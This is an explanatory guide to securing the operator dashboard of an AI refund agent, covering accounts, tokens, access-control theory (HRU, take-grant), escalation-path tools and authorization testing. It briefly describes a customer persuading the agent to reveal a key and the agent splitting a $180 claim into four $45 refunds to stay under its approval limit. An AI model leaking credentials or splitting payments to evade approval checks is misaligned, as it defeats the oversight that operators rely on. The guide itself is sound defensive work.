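| A sealed emergency account | A way in when normal logins fail | Another powerful credential to guard and test |

Individual accounts should be in place before a second approver is required, because a second approval adds little if the server cannot tell whether it came from a different person. The wall screen can keep its own token even though many people look at it, because that token can only read the agent's status and cannot take actions that would need to be traced to someone.

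A separate service account helps only if its permissions are narrow. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, examined the default permissions on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems. The researchers compromised a single service account and gained privileged access to data in a customer's project and to restricted source code in one of Google's own projects. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain how the platform uses these accounts. A narrower default would also protect administrators who don't read the documentation. The refund shop should give its agent, its reporting script and its payment relay an account each, start every account with no permissions, and add only those its program needs.

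The shop has to choose how long its short-lived tokens last. A thief who copies a token at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 15 days for a 30-day token and seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute one. The benefit of a short lifetime disappears if the laptop also stores a long-lasting credential that renews the token automatically, since the thief can take that too. Renewal should depend on something harder to copy, such as the hardware key, and the server should check the person's current role at each renewal.

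If tokens expire after 15 minutes, 40 people working eight-hour shifts need 1,280 tokens a day. Software can handle the renewals, but if the issuing service fails, everyone is locked out within 15 minutes. The token for the stop page should therefore last a whole shift. Someone who steals it can only stop the agent and delay customers, which is less harmful than leaving an operator unable to stop a faulty agent because a token has expired.

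If the shop issues two new credentials a week and each takes five minutes to review, the second approver spends less than nine hours a year on reviews. The wait for approval is a bigger problem, because often only one operator is on duty, but most new credentials can wait until morning. The approver needs to see who wants the credential, what it permits and when it expires.

The shop needs an emergency account for times when it cannot wait for normal access, for instance if the login service fails or both administrators are ill. The account must have an administrator's powers and work without the login service. Because this credential is shared, the shop needs other ways to control its use and record who used it. It can seal each half of the password in a separate envelope and give the envelopes to different people, so that no one can use the account alone. Whoever opens an envelope signs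 and dates it, and every login to the account sends an alarm to all the operators and auditors. After each use, the shop changes the password and seals new envelopes. It should also open the envelopes twice a year as a drill, to check that the password still works.

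## Testing whether an observer can gain control

Separate accounts give each person their own row in the access matrix, but a correct row does not show what rights its holder could gain later. In the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, an attacker reached the records of more than 100 million customers. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, trace this to a permission to switch roles. The attacker controlled a cloud server whose role could take on a second role that could read the bank's stored files. In Hu and Khurshid's simplified model of the breach, the server's own row does not include the right to read those files.

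For the refund shop, the question is whether any sequence of allowed steps, starting from the permissions an observer holds today, can give that observer a control right. Let M₀ be today's matrix, and let M₀ →* M mean that some sequence of allowed steps turns M₀ into M. Subject s can gain right r over object o if and only if

there is an M such that M₀ →* M and r ∈ M[s,o].

Looking up one cell of the initial access matrix, M₀, is easy. Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that a question about every state the system could reach needs a different kind of analysis.

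The shop also has to decide whom it trusts. An administrator can give the auditor any right, so if administrators are included, the answer to whether the auditor can gain control is always yes. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), who posed this "safety" question in *Protection in Operating Systems*, suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix first. The shop would delete its two administrators and check what everyone else could do.

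### Why no general method exists

Harrison and colleagues modeled a system as a matrix and a fixed list of commands. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give a colleague the right to read it.

"Protection in Operating Systems" proves that the safety question, whether a subject can gain a right it lacks, is undecidable in general for systems that store rights in an access matrix. No algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system. The proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one to keep them in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine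 is currently reading that cell, the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that swaps a few rights. When the machine runs past the end of the used tape, the command also creates another subject.

A particular right then appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can answer the safety question for every matrix. Tripunitara and Li showed that the same limit applies when the question is about a named subject, object and right, which is the version the shop needs.

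The result rules out a universal tester, but someone can still prove that a particular dashboard is safe. Harrison and colleagues also identified restricted cases that an algorithm can decide, including systems in which every command performs a single operation. Their proof for this case wrongly ignored commands that delete things, and Tripunitara and Li later repaired it. Few real systems meet this restriction, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

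Whether an observer can gain control is also decidable when no command can create subjects or objects, because the number of possible matrices is then finite. Checking them all may still take impractically long in a large system. Even the small refund shop, with four parties and nine operations, has 36 yes-or-no entries and so about 69 billion possible matrices. If the allowed steps only add rights, a program can instead keep applying them until no new rights appear, which takes at most 36 additions.

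### The take-grant model

The take-grant model avoids undecidability by fixing the rules in advance. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) presents it as a response to the 1976 result. The model is a graph whose points represent parties and things, and whose labeled arrows represent rights. A party with "take" over a point can copy any right that point holds. A party with "grant" over a point can give it any right the party holds. Parties can also create new points and remove rights.

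*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) and *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that an algorithm can answer the question for this model in time proportional to the number of points and arrows. It is this fast because it looks for certain paths in the graph instead of simulating every sequence of steps. If all the points are active parties, the auditor can gain a right whenever a chain of take or grant arrows connects the auditor to someone who has it.

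The arrows in that chain can point either way. Suppose an operator can take rights from the auditor, but the auditor can take nothing from the operator. The auditor creates a shared folder and keeps the "take" and "grant" rights over it. The operator takes the "grant" right over the folder from the auditor and uses it to give the folder the right to approve refunds. The auditor then uses "take" to get that right from the folder.

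This requires the operator's cooperation, which an attacker with a stolen observer account may not have. Snyder therefore gives a test for theft, in which someone gains a right without any existing holder granting it to anyone. A holder might still be tricked into helping in another way. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of parties who must act. If that number is one and the observer can be that party, the observer needs no accomplice. Otherwise, someone else has to act, such as a colleague who hands over the right.

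Real products have more than these four rules. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concluded that the model can find security flaws in existing systems if it is suitably extended. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguished gaining the authority to read something from merely obtaining a copy of it. The four rules miss this distinction, which matters especially for dashboards because someone who obtains a copy of a password or key can use it to gain authority.

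### From "read settings" to "change settings"

Suppose a developer at the shop writes a script that lowers the refund limit every night. The script has its own service account, and the server accepts its changes without requiring a second person to confirm them, because nobody is awake to do so. The developer stores the script's key on the settings page, which shows the full key.

The shop draws this as a graph, with a point for each party, credential and operation, and an arrow wherever one leads to another. The auditor can reach "change settings" in four steps.

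| From | To | Why the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Read settings | The auditor's role permits it |
| Read settings | Script's key | The page displays the key |
| Script's key | Script's account | The server accepts the key as proof of identity |
| Script's account | Change settings | The script needs this permission |

Every arrow has a sensible reason except the second, which disappears if the page stops displaying the key. A search starting from the auditor then reaches only the three reading operations and "stop". The shop also has to replace the key, since someone may already have copied it.

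Removing the first arrow would also block the auditor, who needs to see the settings. It would still leave a second path open, because the agent's service account can also read the settings, so a customer might persuade the agent to repeat the key in a conversation.

The safest repair is for the shop to build the nightly limit into the server and delete the script's account, so that no key exists. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential that the system never issued.

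### How well graph tools work

Nobody can draw a large company's permission graph by hand. Hu and Khurshid reviewed more than 14,000 operations on Amazon's cloud platform and derived 219 templates for how permissions can pass from one account, role or service to another. Their tool, TAC, uses these templates to search for a path from an untrusted account to a sensitive permission.

TAC found the escalation in all 500 generated test configurations, while three existing tools missed 12%, 20% and 26% of them. The existing tools also missed the escalations in the study's two real company configurations, which involved paths of five or more steps. This is good evidence that existing tools miss long paths, but weaker evidence that TAC misses almost nothing, because the team that built TAC also generated the 500 configurations, using a language model, and the study included only two real cases.

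TAC checked the largest real configuration, with 251 users, roles and services, in less than 40 seconds, so a company could run such a check before every permission change. Someone has to add templates when Amazon introduces services that pass permissions in new ways.

A graph based on written permissions can also be wrong about what they allow. *KubeFence* (2025) notes that Kubernetes roles do not inspect the contents of a request, so a person who may use a resource can use all its features. A graph that labeled "get" on nodes/proxy as reading would have missed the path to running commands. A graph may also show an escalation path that does not work. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), which proposes a graph for groups of AI agents, treats a positive result as a reason to review the configuration, not as proof that an escalation happened. Because both kinds of error are possible,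 the shop still has to test the running server.

### The 108 cases

The *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, recommends writing the permission table in a file that both people and programs can read. A test program then logs in under each role, tries each operation, and compares the results with the file.

People and programs can reach the refund dashboard through the screen, the programming interface and chat commands. With four parties and nine operations, these three routes give 108 cases to test. If the same rules apply on every route, the server should allow 66 and refuse 42.

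| Party | Operations to allow | Operations to refuse | Refusal tests on three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Read status, conversations and settings; stop | 5 | 15 |
| Shift operator | The same four, plus resume, approve and instruct | 2 | 6 |
| Administrator | All nine | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's service account | Read conversations and settings | 7 | 21 |

Each of the 42 refusals needs its own test, because an action refused on the screen may still be allowed through the chat command. OpenClaw's allowlist flaw was in a chat command. To catch the Kubernetes flaw, the test program would also have had to send the same request in more than one form, so 108 is a minimum.

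OWASP's sample program checks only the status code that the server returns. The shop's program should also reread the refund limit after the auditor tries to change it, because a server can report an error and still make the change. These tests should run on a copy of the dashboard that has no connection to real payments.

The 108 cases treat "read conversations" as one operation, although the agent may read only the conversation it is handling. Restrictions like this are a common source of flaws. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source web applications. In 41 of these flaws the server checked the wrong item, and in 40 it made no check. On one shopping platform, staff with permission to edit customer accounts could also edit an administrator's account and take it over.

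Six of the shop's nine operations have a condition under which a normally allowed request is refused. For example, no one may approve a refund they prompted themselves. Testing each condition on each route adds at least 18 tests.

### Four situations that need their own tests

Permissions can also fail when an account or the server changes state, so the shop should add tests for four such situations.

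| Situation | What the test does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh installation | Tries all nine operations on all three routes without logging in, then tries known default passwords | The server refuses everything |
| Revoked account | Opens the dashboard, revokes the account, then uses the open page and any saved token | The next request fails, and no new work starts |
| Reconnecting client | Reconnects as an observer and requests an operator's scopes | The observer gets no more than before |
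| Upgrade | Runs the full set before and after, on a copy with the existing accounts | The results match, except where the shop intended a change |

The first row alone adds 27 tests without a login. The reconnection test would have caught the OpenClaw flaw that let operators become administrators. The upgrade test has to use existing accounts because an upgrade can leave old passwords and permissions in place.

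The 108 cases, 18 conditions and 27 tests without a login add up to 153 tests. At two seconds each, they take about five minutes, so the shop can run them before every release.

### What the tests miss

A test program covers only the routes it was written to test. If the shop adds a phone app, there are 36 more cases to test, including 14 that should be refused, but the old tests will still pass. A tenth operation adds 12 cases on the original three routes. OWASP writes that most authorization problems arise when developers add or change features without working out the effect on permissions. The shop can reduce this risk by blocking any release in which the server offers an operation or route missing from the permission file.

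Reading the source code can uncover routes that nobody thought to test. Yang and colleagues' tool, FLINT, uses a language model to list the places where a program handles requests and the checks that protect them, then verifies those checks with fixed rules. In five complete applications, it flagged about half of the 786 request handlers. The researchers read the 24 most serious warnings and judged eight to be real or plausible flaws.

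General-purpose coding agents were better than FLINT at telling faulty code from repaired code. Given code from before and after a known repair, Claude Code flagged only the faulty version in about 80% of cases, compared with 63% for FLINT. But FLINT more often identified the exact place an attacker would exploit. Either could help the shop find missing tests, but a person still has to check the results.

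Tests of the dashboard also miss permissions in connected systems. The nightly script is not one of the four parties, so all 108 cases can pass while the script's key is visible. The permission graph would reveal the problem only if it included the script.

Single-step tests cannot catch harmful combinations of actions either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes sequences in which every action is permitted but the combined effect exceeds what anyone intended. The refund agent may pay up to $50 without approval, so it could pay a $180 claim as four refunds of $45. A daily limit per customer would prevent this.

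### Permission reviews and alerts

In a permission review, someone other than the administrators examines whether each account, key and connected system still needs each of its permissions. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) explains that this is useful even after formal checks, because those checks find only violations of written goals and miss excessive permissions outside them. The paper cites OPMonitor, a tool that compares permissions with a baseline inferred from activity logs to look for excessive ones.

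The shop could do the same every three months by listing the permissions that nobody has used since the last review. Reviewing 40 accounts at three minutes each would take two hours. The reviewer should not remove every unused permission automatically, because the emergency account and the stop button may go unused for years and still be essential.

Alerts can catch a problem between reviews. One alert should go off whenever an observer's account succeeds in resuming the agent, approving a refund, sending an instruction, or changing settings or permissions. An observer should never be able to do any of these, so a success means that the server or the permission table is wrong, and the alert should produce very few false alarms. Refused attempts are a weaker signal, since people sometimes click the wrong button, but 20 in a minute are worth investigating.

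The alert works only if the log records what happened. Yang and colleagues found a flaw that let a user delete another person's access token, and the application logged the deletion only as a generic event. The Kubernetes audit log had a similar gap. The shop should therefore generate alerts in the code that saves settings and in the relay that sends payments, because that is where the effects occur.

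An alert on observers' accounts would also not fire if the auditor used the script's key, because the server would log the change under the script's name. A second alert should compare every settings change with the list of confirmed changes and the script's nightly schedule. When either alert fires, the server should restore the previous setting and suspend the credential without waiting for an operator, since the agent takes 10 actions a minute.

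No study cited here measures how many escalations such reviews and alerts catch, so the shop should test its own. On the test copy, someone can give an observer the right to approve refunds, use that right to approve one, and time how long the alarm takes to reach an operator.
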